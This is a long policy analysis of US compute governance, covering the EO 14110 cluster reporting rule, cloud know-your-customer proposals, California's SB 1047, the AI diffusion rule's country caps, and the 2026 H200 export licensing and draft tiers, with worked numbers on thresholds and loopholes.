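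The rule would have covered American companies, including their foreign branches, and any person or company in the United States. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time, all of them well-resourced technology firms. It put the total burden at 5,000 hours a year, or about 330 hours for each of 15 companies. It expected more companies to exceed the thresholds as the technology advanced, but noted that the department could limit the increase by updating the technical conditions. The government had also updated its limits on computer exports in the 1990s.

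Business groups objected to both the schedule and the trigger. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wrote that BIS had not justified quarterly reports and asked for annual ones. Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, a submission for the Center for Data Innovation, objected to using computing thresholds at all. Annual reports would have cost companies less but given the government much less information. With annual reports, a cluster exactly on the line could complete about twelve training runs of 10^26 operations between reports.

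### Revocation

President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before BIS had finalized its proposed rule. The revocation is in section 2(ggg) of Executive Order 14148, according to a note in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, a reprint of a chapter of federal law on AI. Some later papers, including Ansari's, wrongly attribute it to Executive Order 14179, which Trump signed three days later. That order (Federal Register, 2025) describes Biden's order as already revoked and directs officials to review all agency actions taken under it.

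The answers to the 2024 survey do not appear to be public, as the secrecy provision would suggest. Ansari nevertheless credits the order with showing that reporting rules based on computing power can be administered and that cloud companies can do the reporting. The evidence for this is thin, since BIS carried out one survey, aimed at model developers, and the quarterly system never started. Nobody outside the government can tell how complete the answers were, and Ansari grants that such reports remain untested against companies that try to evade them.

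### Cloud companies as gatekeepers

The government learns from a report on a cluster that the capacity exists, but not who uses it. AI developers often rent computing power from cloud companies, and several researchers have proposed that these companies check their customers. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, took the idea from banking, where the law requires banks to verify their clients' identities. A cloud company would establish the identity and ultimate owners of any customer that used computing power above a threshold, keep records, and report customers that fit a high-risk profile set by the government.

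Egan and Heim argue that renting out chips gives a government finer control than selling them. A seller cannot recall an exported chip or stop the buyer from combining it with others. With rented chips, the provider can cut off one customer and keep serving the rest. It also knows how much each customer uses, because it bills by the chip-hour, and it can convert chip-hours into operations without looking at the customer's code or data.

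Heim and colleagues describe two ways to do the conversion. A provider can multiply the peak speed of the chips assigned to a customer by the rental time and an assumed utilization. This takes only billing data, but it mainly shows the most computation the customer could have done. For a closer estimate, the provider can use readings from the hardware, such as operation counters on the chips, traffic between machines and power consumption.

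It is harder to tell what a customer is using the chips for. Egan and Heim note that training a model and running one for many users can both take a great deal of computing power. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic. But no one has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work.

Egan and Heim defined their threshold as a total number of operations. Heim and colleagues later recommended that providers also track the rate, because customers can split a total among providers. Suppose a customer rents 38,000 H100s for 30 days from each of three providers in turn, moving the partly trained model each time. At 34% utilization, the training takes 10^26 operations, but each provider sees only a third of them. A rate threshold would catch this customer, because each provider can see that the customer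 is computing fast enough to reach 10^26 operations within 90 days. It would still miss a customer that rented small amounts from many providers at once, unless the providers shared information, which Egan and Heim warn US antitrust law may restrict.

Some bank customers have used the same tactic. US banks must report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, and some customers began to split their payments to stay below that amount, which Congress eventually made a crime. Regulators did not enforce the reporting duty between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied until the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. Financial institutions in the United States spent an estimated $40.7 billion on compliance with financial crime rules in 2022, but Egan and Heim expect the burden on cloud companies to be low because very few customers use enough computing power to matter.

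Companies that train models in their own data centers are a problem for any such scheme. Heim and colleagues observed in 2024 that the most advanced AI research took place at the largest data center operators or in partnership with them, and they want the duties to cover a company's internal use too. But a company that checks itself gives a regulator much weaker evidence than a supplier that checks a customer.

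Executive Order 14110 went partway toward a gatekeeper system. Under it, the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of all their foreign customers, however little computing they rented. Critics said this would do little against hackers and would harm privacy and the competitiveness of American providers. American developers had to report their large training runs, but cloud companies did not have to confirm these reports. Heim and colleagues found no explicit authority to require a provider to stop a foreign customer from training a model that might later be misused.

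### California's SB 1047

California came close to giving cloud companies this role at home. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which passed in late August, mainly regulated developers of "covered models," meaning models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train, along with expensive adaptations of them. The bill also placed duties on anyone who operated a large computing cluster and took most of its definition of a cluster from the executive order.

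| | Executive order (2023) | BIS proposal (2024) | SB 1047 (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Single data center | Any | Any |
| Network speed | Over 100 Gbit/s | Over 300 Gbit/s | Over 100 Gbit/s |
| Operations per second | 10^20 | More than 10^20 | At least 10^20 |
| Use | "For training AI" | "For AI training" | Able to train AI |
| Sparsity | Not mentioned | Excluded | Not mentioned |
| Number format | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
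| Main duty | Report the cluster | Report every quarter | Identify large customers |

The bill covered any cluster that "can be used" to train AI, which removed the possible exemption for clusters built to run finished models. It also replaced the order's duty to disclose hardware with a duty to supervise the people using it.

The operator's duties began when a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model. The operator then had to record the customer's identity, means of payment, contact details and business purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. It had to repeat these checks whenever the customer came back for that much computing power. It also had to log the customer's IP addresses and keep records of its checks for seven years in case the state's attorney general asked for them. It had to be able to promptly shut down everything the customer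 was using to train or run models. A California Assembly committee analysis called these duties "know your customer" requirements.

The trigger was vague because the duty gave no time period. A customer who rented a tenth of a cluster exactly on the line could reach 10^26 operations in about 290 days at 40% utilization, and the operator would have had to decide whether that was enough to train a covered model. The duty also depended on there being a customer, so it did not clearly apply to a company that trained models on its own machines. Operators faced penalties of at most $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones, capped at $10 million for related violations. These sums are small next to the $100 million cost of a covered model, although the attorney general could also seek damages and court orders.

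Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, quoted in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), he asked whether regulation should depend on the cost and number of computations behind a model or on the risks the system poses. This is a serious objection to the rules on developers, who can test a finished model for dangerous abilities, but a less serious one to the rules on cluster operators. An operator cannot test a model that a customer has not yet trained, and the amount of computing power a customer uses is one of the few things it knows.

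California enacted a narrower law, SB 53, in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* lists it as a law on large developers of AI models. The law includes assessments of catastrophic risk and revives the earlier bill's plan for a public computing cluster, but it leaves out the duties on cluster operators.

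## Country caps in the AI diffusion rule

In January 2025, a week before President Joe Biden left office, BIS issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI diffusion rule. It capped the total computing power of the AI chips that BIS would license to each of more than 100 countries through 2027. Once a country reached its cap, BIS would issue no more licenses for it. Biden's earlier executive order had only required owners of clusters above its 10^20 threshold to report information.

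BIS set a compliance date of May 15, 2025, but abandoned the rule two days earlier, so the caps were never tested in practice. The rule's drafters still had to decide details that a reporting requirement can leave vague, such as whether a chip counts after it breaks or is transferred to a new owner.

### Three groups of countries

Earlier controls on AI chips required a license only for China and certain other destinations. The diffusion rule extended the requirement to data-center AI chips sent anywhere in the world, then eased or tightened it according to the buyer's country. The law firm Covington's guide to the rule, *U.S. Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025), groups countries into three tiers.

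The top tier was the United States and 18 allies. Ten were in the European Union (Germany, France, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium, Ireland, Denmark, Sweden and Finland), and the others were Britain, Norway, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. Companies headquartered and located there could buy any number of chips without a license, though they had to sign a certificate promising not to pass the chips on to buyers elsewhere. BIS kept its presumption of denial for the bottom tier, which was Macau and the 23 arms-embargoed countries of Country Group D:5, including China and Russia.

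Every other country fell into the middle group, including Poland, Switzerland, Israel, India, Singapore and Brazil. *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026), an investor newsletter critical of the rule, counts more than 120 countries in this group. *The AI Diffusion Framework* (Harithas, 2025) compares the three groups to first class, coach and no ticket on a train. The country tiers of the 1990s limited the power of each computer but never set a national total.

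The rule's restrictions depended on both the chips' destination and the home country of the buyer's ultimate parent company. A Chinese company's data center in Germany was treated like one in China, and a Polish company's data center in Germany did not qualify for the allies' exemption.

### One allocation for every country

For each country in the middle group, BIS would presume in favor of approving licenses until they added up to 790 million TPP, counted from the start of 2025 to the end of 2027. After that it would refuse them. In H100s, the country allocation comes to

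790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900.

A country could get up to twice as much, 1.58 billion TPP, if its government gave the US government satisfactory assurances about protecting the chips. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* puts the two totals at about 50,000 and 100,000 high-end chips. The larger total is close to the reporting threshold in Biden's executive order, 10^20 operations per second, which equals 1.6 billion TPP if the operations are in FP16. No countries were on the list for the larger allocation when BIS published the rule.

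The allocation did not vary with a country's size or wealth. Malta would have had about one H100 for every 11 people and India one for every 29,000.

The per-device limit still decided which chips counted toward a country's cap, because only data-center chips in the upper tier of the 2023 limits used up the allocation. Nvidia's H20 fell below that tier, so a country that had reached its cap could have kept buying H20s. About 334,000 of them would have matched the computing performance of the whole allocation.

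The rule presumed approval for companies from allied countries building anywhere outside the embargoed group, but it also allowed no new licenses for a middle-group country once its allocation was full. It was therefore unclear whether an American company could get a license to ship chips to its own data center in a country at its cap, since both provisions would have applied.

### Routes outside the allocation

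BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), the press release for the rule, describes three ways to bring chips into a middle-group country without using up its allocation. The table adds the limits from AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a copy of the regulatory text.

| Route | Limit | In H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary license | 790 million TPP per country through 2027 | 49,900 |
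| Ordinary license, with government assurances | Up to 1.58 billion TPP per country through 2027 | 99,800 |
| Small orders | 26.9 million TPP per customer per year | 1,700 |
| National validated end user | 633 million TPP per company per country in early 2025, rising to 5.064 billion in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 |
| Universal validated end user | 25% of the company's capacity outside the allied group, 7% in any one country there | Depends on the company |

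The small-order exception was meant to let buyers such as universities and ordinary businesses get chips without a license. "Customer" meant the ultimate parent company that would own the chips, so a parent with ten subsidiaries had one allowance. Shipments from all suppliers counted toward that allowance, and suppliers had to ship directly to the customer, without distributors. The customer certified that it had not used up its allowance, and the supplier sent BIS a copy of the certification within 30 days of shipping. Suppliers also had to notify BIS before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP, which is about 200 H100s.

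The allowance renewed each January and did not count against the country's allocation. Thirty unrelated customers buying their full allowance in one year would have received 807 million TPP, more than their country's allocation for all three years. To evade the cap, a buyer would have needed companies with separate owners on paper, and BIS would have had to detect the connection from certificates that the customers themselves signed.

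Larger buyers could apply to become validated end users, companies that BIS approves in advance. A company from any country outside the embargoed group could seek national status, which covered its data centers in one country. The allowance under this status was 633 million TPP at the start of 2025. It grew by 316.5 million each quarter until early 2026, then by 791 million a quarter, and reached 5.064 billion in 2027. By then a single national validated end user could have held more than six times its host country's allocation.

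The rule also did not limit how many such companies a country could have. Three of them at full size in 2027 would have held 15.2 billion TPP, 19 times the host country's allocation. The "country cap" therefore limited only what BIS would let into a country for companies it had not vetted.

Universal status was open only to companies from the United States and the 18 allies. Companies with this status could build data centers in any number of countries outside the embargoed group, but they had to keep at least 75% of their total capacity in those 19 countries and could place no more than 7% in any other country. American companies also had to keep at least half of their capacity in the United States.

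A company with the equivalent of a million H100s could therefore have placed 250,000 of them in middle-group countries, but no more than 70,000 in any one country, so it would have needed at least four countries to use its full share. Once it reached 25%, each additional chip it sent there would have required three more at home or in an allied country. Because the limits were percentages of the company's total, they set no fixed ceiling on how many chips it could place in middle-group countries.

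Validated companies had to meet security standards that would have been demanding for most data centers. They needed staff vetting, yearly certification by an outside assessor, round-the-clock guard patrols or intrusion detection, and windowless server rooms. They also had to remove advanced Chinese chips and networking equipment from their supply chains. If one company owned the chips and another operated them, both had to be validated.

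### Reasons for the numbers

The administration wanted to control where developers trained the most powerful models. In the press release, National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan said the rule would keep the infrastructure for that training in the United States and closely allied countries, and would counter adversaries' evasion of existing controls. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also gave an economic aim, ensuring that "the world's AI runs on American rails."

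In the rule's preamble, reproduced in FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), BIS cited intelligence assessments that AI models could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction and support cyberattacks and mass surveillance. BIS also wrote that the same models could bring large economic and social benefits if vetted organizations used them under secure conditions. This is why the rule sets much larger allowances for validated buyers than for unvetted ones.

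In *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), BIS said it chose a three-year schedule to make supply predictable for industry while limiting the spread of the most advanced models and "largest clusters at any given time." It set no figures beyond 2027 because security needs and the industry were changing, and it planned to review the allocations every year. According to Export Compliance Daily, BIS said small orders do not pose "significant national security risks."

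These reasons explain the structure of the limits, but not why the country total is 790 million TPP instead of half or twice that. BIS evidently chose round numbers of H100s and converted them into TPP. Every figure in the quarterly schedule for national validated end users is an exact multiple of 15,825, just under the H100's score, with the first 40,000 times that number and the last 320,000 times. The country allocation is exactly 50,000 times 15,800.

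The rule also controlled the export of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more. A country that put its whole allocation of 50,000 H100s into one cluster and achieved 40% of its peak FP16 speed could have trained such a model in about 59 days. The allocation therefore limited how far middle-group countries could go beyond the level BIS worried about, but it did not keep them from reaching it. This limit also depended on the assumption that a country's buyers would not pool their chips.

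Validated companies had allowances big enough for much larger training runs, so BIS relied on restricting how they used the chips. Without permission, they could not train a controlled model outside the allied group, or rent out chips for someone from outside the group to do so. They could still run finished models for customers there and fine-tune them, if the fine-tuning took no more than 25% of the original training operations.

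### Licensed, shipped or installed

A cap on cumulative shipments counts every chip that has entered a country since a starting date, while a cap on installed capacity counts only the chips there now. Suppose a country imports 40,000 H100s in 2025, and in 2027 their owners scrap 15,000 of them or resell them abroad. Under a shipment cap of 49,900, the country can import 9,900 more. Under an installed cap of the same size, it can import 24,900 more.

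The diffusion rule called each country's allocation a "cumulative installed base," but BIS was to measure it by adding up the TPP it had licensed for that country since the beginning of 2025. Chips that arrived earlier did not count, so a country that already had 30,000 H100s could have added 49,900 more, for a total of 79,900. The formula also did not subtract chips that later broke or left the country.

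The formula counted licensed exports, including any that never shipped. To discourage unused licenses, BIS required a purchase order with each application and would generally license only the quantity ordered. It also cut the usual life of these licenses from four years to one. These measures would have made it harder for buyers to reserve part of a country's allocation for chips they might never order.

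Counting licenses lets BIS use records it already has. Applicants had to calculate the aggregate TPP of each item and file a separate application for each country, so BIS could add up the results without inspecting anything abroad. It planned to publish running totals by country. But these totals could only have included what BIS had approved. If smugglers had moved 5,000 chips from Malaysia to China, Malaysia's total would have stayed the same, and BIS would have had no total for China.

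For national validated end users, the rule did count installed capacity. Chips that a company lost, damaged, moved away or resold no longer used up its allowance. This was fairer to companies replacing old equipment, but it rewarded false reports of losses. A company could have reported 10,000 working H100s as broken and imported 10,000 more. If it had secretly sold the old ones, the official count would have missed them.

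Someone therefore has to track chips for as long as they work. Validated companies had to report their inventories to BIS twice a year, and the security guidelines called for an account of every facility, any chips in transit, and the reasons for any losses. National validated end users also had to list their customers. BIS could review records on site. Companies needed verifiable disposal procedures so that discarded chips did not return to use above the caps.

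BIS also asked those applying for national status how they would prove that chips had not left the country, and suggested timing a chip's replies to nearby secure servers. A signal in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds is at most 200 kilometers from the server. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is farther away, because the network may be busy. The test also needs a way to confirm that the reply comes from the chip and not from another computer near the server.

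The percentage limits on universal validated end users required the most information, because they depended on everything the company and its corporate relatives owned worldwide. Scrapping chips in one country could raise the company's share in another. If the company with a million H100s retired 200,000 old ones in the United States, the 250,000 it had in middle-group countries would rise from 25% to 31% of its total. The rule barred companies from transferring or installing more than 25%, so the company could not have sent more chips, but the wording left unclear whether the company would already have been in breach.

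One less prominent change concerned clusters directly. When exporters notified BIS before shipping less powerful chips to China or another embargoed destination, they now had to state whether the chips would go into a computing cluster and, if so, the completed cluster's aggregate TPP. Exporters could have learned this figure only from the buyer.

### The same allocation in newer chips

Because BIS set the allocation in TPP, the number of chips it covers falls as chips improve. Nvidia's B200, the successor to the H100, has a TPP of 36,000, and the chips in its GB300 systems have a TPP of 60,000. The table shows how many of each chip fit into 790 million TPP and how much FP16 computing power they supply in total.

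| Chip | TPP | Chips within the allocation | Total dense FP16 speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | about 15,830 | 49,900 | 49 exaFLOPS |
| B200 | 36,000 | 21,900 | 49 exaFLOPS |
| GB300 | 60,000 | 13,200 | 33 exaFLOPS |
| Rubin | 140,000 | 5,600 | 23 exaFLOPS |

At Nvidia's planned density, 5,600 Rubin chips draw about 14 megawatts, so by 2026 a country's entire three-year allocation would have fit in one modest data center. The small-order exception would have covered 192 Rubin chips a year, enough for two full racks of 72.

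For the most part, a limit on computing power should allow fewer chips as each chip becomes more powerful. If BIS had allowed 50,000 chips of any kind, a country could have multiplied its capacity nearly nine times by waiting for Rubin. With a limit in TPP, a country that chose B200s would have had the same computing power as one that chose H100s, from fewer than half as many chips.

The last two rows are harder to defend. GB300 chips score high because of FP4, a format that H100s do not support. A developer who trains in FP16 would have got a third less computing power by using an allocation on GB300s instead of H100s, and less than half as much by using it on Rubins. A company that answers chatbot queries in FP4 would have got about 200 exaFLOPS from Rubins, twice what H100s could provide in FP8, their fastest format for AI. The cap would have become tighter for FP16 training and looser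 for FP4 inference, though BIS's stated reasons called for neither change.

A fixed total also shrinks relative to the largest clusters elsewhere. BIS probably intended this for unvetted buyers, because it was concerned with the largest clusters "at any given time" and offered growing companies the validated route. The allowance of a national validated end user rose eightfold in TPP, from the equivalent of 40,000 H100s in early 2025 to 320,000 (5.064 billion TPP) in 2027, but this growth was less generous than it looked. If the company bought Rubins, the 2027 allowance would have covered about 36,000 chips.

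### Objections and replies

On the day the rule was released, Ned Finkle, Nvidia's vice president for government affairs, wrote that it would do nothing for American security and would restrict technology already common in gaming computers. The second complaint was overstated, because BIS kept a license exception that let suppliers ship chips not designed or marketed for data centers to all but the embargoed countries and companies based in them. Finkle was right on the broader point that the rule put the government in charge of how many chips an American company could sell to friendly countries.

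Oracle, which rents out computing power worldwide, had objected to the draft rule a week earlier. Ken Glueck, an executive vice president, argued that it would shrink the market for American cloud and chip companies and push the rest of the world toward Chinese technology. A cloud company that concentrated its foreign data centers in one country had particular reason to worry about the 7% limit. If its chips were equivalent to 500,000 H100s in total, it could have put the equivalent of only 35,000 in Malaysia, however many customers it had there. Defenders could answer that the universal route spared such companies from applying for a license for each site, and that the limit prevented any one middle-group country from hosting a large part of America's computing power.

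The European Union objected to the way the rule divided its members. The allied group included ten of them but left out the other 17, among them Poland, Portugal and Austria. This conflicted with the EU's single market, in which goods are supposed to move freely. A French company that had bought chips under the allies' exemption would have needed permission from BIS to move them to a data center in Warsaw, unless it had universal validated status. European Commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič responded that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk.

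The rule did let those 17 countries get more chips through government assurances or national validated end users. These routes would have eased the shortage, but they would not have removed the insult or justified putting Spain and Portugal in different groups. Country caps require such distinctions, whereas a cap per cluster or per customer avoids them if the same threshold applies everywhere.

The argument about China depends on whether Chinese suppliers could have replaced American chips. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS under President Donald Trump, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and would deliver most or all of them within China. That is fewer than the 320,000 H100s that one validated company could have held in one country by 2027. On those figures, buyers in the middle group had no alternative to American chips in the short run,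 which supports the rule's defenders.

The objection is stronger over a longer period. A government that expects Washington to limit how many chips it can buy has a reason to invest in other suppliers, even if their products are worse today. Huawei has since begun to market its large systems abroad. Gayed writes that the rule drove allied governments to negotiate with suppliers outside the United States, but names no government that did.

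Anthropic supported the rule but wanted part of it to be stricter. In April 2025 it warned that smugglers could use the exception for small orders and asked the government to lower the exception's limit of about 1,700 H100s. It also proposed letting middle-group countries with strong protections obtain more chips through agreements with Washington. Nvidia dismissed Anthropic's accounts of smuggling as tall tales. Anthropic was worried about companies that would pass chips on to China, while Nvidia was concerned about customers who wanted the chips for themselves. A national cap counts both kinds of buyer toward the same total, so it can stop the smugglers only after the country has used up its allocation.

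### From non-enforcement to removal

The Trump administration sided with the critics. On May 13, 2025, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, and Kessler told enforcement officials not to apply it. *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) argued that the rule's burdensome requirements would have stifled innovation and that it reduced dozens of countries to "second-tier status." On the same day, BIS warned companies about the risks of using Huawei's Ascend chips, so it still intended to influence the choice between American and Chinese suppliers.

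BIS promised a replacement and a formal rescission, but took 18 months to publish one. The rule's entry in the government's regulatory agenda was retitled "Rescinding: Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion" (BIS, 2025), but the text stayed on the books. Lawyers were unsure which parts still mattered. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the doubts concerned provisions that had written earlier BIS guidance into law. Even if clients could ignore a quota that BIS had disowned, they could not necessarily ignore older interpretations in the same document.

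BIS removed most of the diffusion rule on November 19, 2026, as part of its new rule on renting chips to Chinese companies. It deleted the country allocations, the small-order exception, the limits on validated end users and the controls on model weights. It kept an exception for companies that make and store chips, as well as its worldwide jurisdiction over foreign-made AI chips that depend on American technology.

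BIS never enforced the diffusion rule, according to the November notice, as reported in Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026). BIS therefore never turned down a license because a country had reached its allocation, and nobody could observe whether the caps would have reduced smuggling, kept large training runs in allied countries or driven customers to Huawei. Some buyers may have changed their orders during the four months when they expected the caps to apply, but that would show the effect of the announcement rather than of an enforced cap. The public dashboard on which BIS had planned to track each country's licensed TPP is dated January 15, 2025, the day the rule appeared in the Federal Register.

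## Limits by order size and sales volume in 2026

At the start of 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was no longer enforcing the diffusion rule's country caps but had not replaced them. The Trump administration then tried two other ways to control quantity. A January rule tied the number of chips a company could sell to China to the number it had sold in the United States. A draft rule, which reporters saw in March, would have set stricter conditions for foreign buyers as their installations grew. The January rule took effect, but the Commerce Department withdrew the draft about two weeks after sending it to other agencies for review.

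### A sales ratio on top of a chip limit

On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that the United States would let approved customers in China buy Nvidia's H200 and similar chips, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the terms and took effect on January 15. These chips still need a license, but BIS now decides case by case, instead of presuming denial, if a chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

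Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with its memory. It matters most when a trained model answers queries, because the chip must repeatedly reread the model's parameters and may spend more time waiting for them than calculating. Tom's Hardware lists the H200 with a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second, and AMD's MI325X with a TPP of 20,800 and a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second. The MI325X only just meets the TPP limit, while Nvidia's B200, with a TPP of 36,000, is far above it.

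The rule also caps volume. For each product, an applicant must show that

TPP exported to China and Macau ÷ TPP shipped to US customers for use in the US ≤ 0.5

The count of US shipments runs from the product's first commercial delivery in the United States to the date of the license application. BIS's introduction to the rule describes the cap by product shipped, while the binding text uses aggregate TPP. The two measures give the same result for a single chip model, because every chip has the same TPP. If US customers had received a million H200s, up to 500,000 could go to China.

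This cap rises as Americans buy more of the product and levels off once they move on to newer chips, whereas the diffusion rule's allocations were fixed. It also discourages the kind of redesign that undermined the 2022 limit. A chip made only for the Chinese market, as Nvidia's A800 and H800 were, has no US sales, so its allowance is zero.

Each product has its own ratio, however, so the rule sets no overall limit on the computing power that Chinese buyers can import. If AMD sells more MI325X chips in the United States, it can export more of them to China, regardless of how many H200s Nvidia has already sent there. Scrapped chips also still count, as they would have under the diffusion rule's country allocations. If American owners retire their H200s while Chinese owners keep theirs running, China could end up with more than half as many as the United States without any exporter breaking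 the rule.

### Why BIS also limited volume

BIS wrote that it wanted to prevent China's advanced computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States, and exports from using up factory capacity needed for American customers. A limit on single chips does little to achieve either aim. The 21,000 TPP limit is more than four times the level that triggered a license requirement in 2023, and a buyer with enough H200s can build a cluster of any size.

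*Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips to China* puts the cap at about 900,000 H200-equivalents, which implies that US customers had received about 1.8 million. The cap would come to 14.2 billion TPP, or 18 times what the diffusion rule would have allotted to a country like Poland for three years. The same analysis cites an average of estimates by CNAS, a Washington think tank, that Huawei could make the equivalent of 390,000 H200s in 2026. If Chinese buyers had imported the full 900,000, their total new computing power would have been more than three times what Huawei alone could supply.

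Exports can also reduce what American buyers receive. IFP, the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, calculates that making 100,000 H200s for China could delay about 75,000 B200s, because both chips use the same type of stacked memory. In TPP, the loss is

(75,000 × 36,000) ÷ (100,000 × 15,832) ≈ 1.7

times what China gains. This is an upper estimate, since it assumes that memory makers cannot increase their output at all. It also does not apply to chips that Nvidia already had in stock, which *Regulations and implications* puts at 700,000 H200s.

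To address this problem, the rule also requires the applicant to certify that its exports will not delay any American order for its advanced chips or divert foundry capacity from chips for American users. The foundry condition covers the making of processors, but the bottleneck in IFP's calculation is memory, which only the condition on delayed orders would cover. In a shortage, that condition could stop exports long before they reached the 50% cap.

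The ratio is a crude measure of the American lead. It leaves out Huawei's chips, smuggled chips and the capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad, all of which add to China's total. It also leaves out the B200s and Rubins that American companies can buy and Chinese companies cannot.

### How exporters show compliance

Exporters have to document both the chip and the quantity, but the checks on the chip are stronger. Before each shipment, an independent laboratory in the United States must confirm that the chips do not exceed the specifications in the license application. The laboratory picks and tests a sample from each batch. It may not have a financial stake in any party to the sale, and BIS can disqualify it at any time.

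For the volume cap, the exporter reports how many units have gone to American customers and supplies evidence that the ratio holds. BIS says it will routinely check the figures by whatever methods it considers appropriate, but no outside auditor has to confirm them. A manufacturer can take most of the numbers from its own sales records, which makes this cap much easier to administer than a limit on installed capacity. A reseller applying for a license would also need the manufacturer's totals.

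If an American buyer secretly resold its chips to a Chinese company, the seller would still record them as American sales. Actual exports would then exceed the official figure, and the inflated American total would raise the limit on exports.

The rule's other conditions cover how the chips are used, but none limits how many the Chinese recipient may connect into one cluster. The exporter must describe the recipient's physical security and its procedures for screening remote users, list any intended cloud customers from China, Russia and six other countries, and confirm that the chips are not for military users.

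BIS limited the new policy to direct exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. The agency still presumes it will deny a license if a company in a third country wants to re-export the chips to China, or if a Chinese company wants them for a data center elsewhere.

### The draft tiers of March 2026

The January rule left open what would replace the diffusion rule for the rest of the world. On February 26, 2026, a Commerce Department rule titled "AI Action Plan Implementation" appeared on a government website as pending review. On March 5, Reuters reporters Alper and Nellis described a document with its possible terms. The draft would have applied to allies too, whereas the diffusion rule had exempted 18 of them from most restrictions.

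The proposed conditions depended on the size of the installation. The table adds the aggregate TPP at the top of each tier, assuming each chip is an Nvidia GB300 with a TPP of 60,000.

| Chips in the installation | Proposed condition | Aggregate TPP in GB300s |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | A license, unless the exporter monitors the chips and the buyer runs software that prevents clustering | Up to 60 million |
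| Up to 100,000 | Assurances from the buyer's government to the US government | Up to 6 billion |
| Up to 200,000 | Possible visits by US export control officials as well | Up to 12 billion |
| 200,000 or more | Investment in US AI data centers by the buyer's country, or security guarantees | Over 12 billion |

Even the lowest tier covered substantial computing power. A thousand GB300s equal about 3,800 H100s by TPP, more than twice what the diffusion rule's small-order exception allowed a customer per year. The second tier reached 7.6 times the rule's basic allocation for a country. The draft would therefore have permitted much larger installations than the country caps did, but would have required far more buyers to negotiate with the U.S. government.

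The software condition targeted buyers who combine small orders. A company could have split 10,000 chips among a dozen sites or subsidiaries to stay in the lowest tier, but the software was supposed to keep it from joining the chips afterward. This would have worked only if the software could resist tampering by owners who physically held the chips. The drafters would also have had to decide how many chips could work together before they counted as a cluster, since a standard server already links eight.

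A tier defined by a number of chips also has to be updated for each chip generation. A thousand H100s have an aggregate TPP of 15.8 million, but a thousand Rubins have 140 million. To keep the lowest tier at 60 million, regulators would have to lower its chip count to about 430 Rubins. To hold FP16 speed constant instead, they would have to set the count at 625.

Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official now at IFP, told Reuters that the rule could help prevent diversion to China and make the largest AI supercomputers more secure. But he considered the license requirements too broad and worried that the administration meant to use them as leverage over allies. The top tier supports this worry to some extent. Inspections and assurances can make chips harder to smuggle, but investing in an American data center does nothing to secure the chips a foreign government receives at home.

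The Commerce Department responded on X the same day, confirming that officials were discussing new rules. It said the rules would not resemble Biden's framework, which it called "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous." It wanted to formalize the approach it had taken in its agreements with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

The department withdrew the draft on March 13 without giving a reason. Freifeld (2026), in *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*, quotes a former official as saying that the withdrawal probably reflected disagreements within the administration. People who knew the draft told her that it also seemed quite burdensome. An administration official described the discussions as preliminary, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). Because of the withdrawal, BIS never had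 to define an "installation" in a regulation or test whether the anti-clustering software worked.

### Quantities set deal by deal

Without general tiers, the administration could still set conditions in bilateral agreements and individual licenses. Saudi Arabia had to give government-to-government assurances before it could buy advanced chips, and both it and the United Arab Emirates agreed to invest in the United States. This approach lets officials fit the terms to each buyer, but other buyers cannot predict how many chips they will be allowed.

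The H200 licenses for China are the best-documented example of quantities set for individual buyers. They followed a summit between Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping. On November 19, 2026, Representative Brian Mast used his authority as a committee chairman to publish the license data, as announced in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Companies had asked to ship more than 3.4 million AI chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026. The Commerce Department approved 879,000, including 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026).

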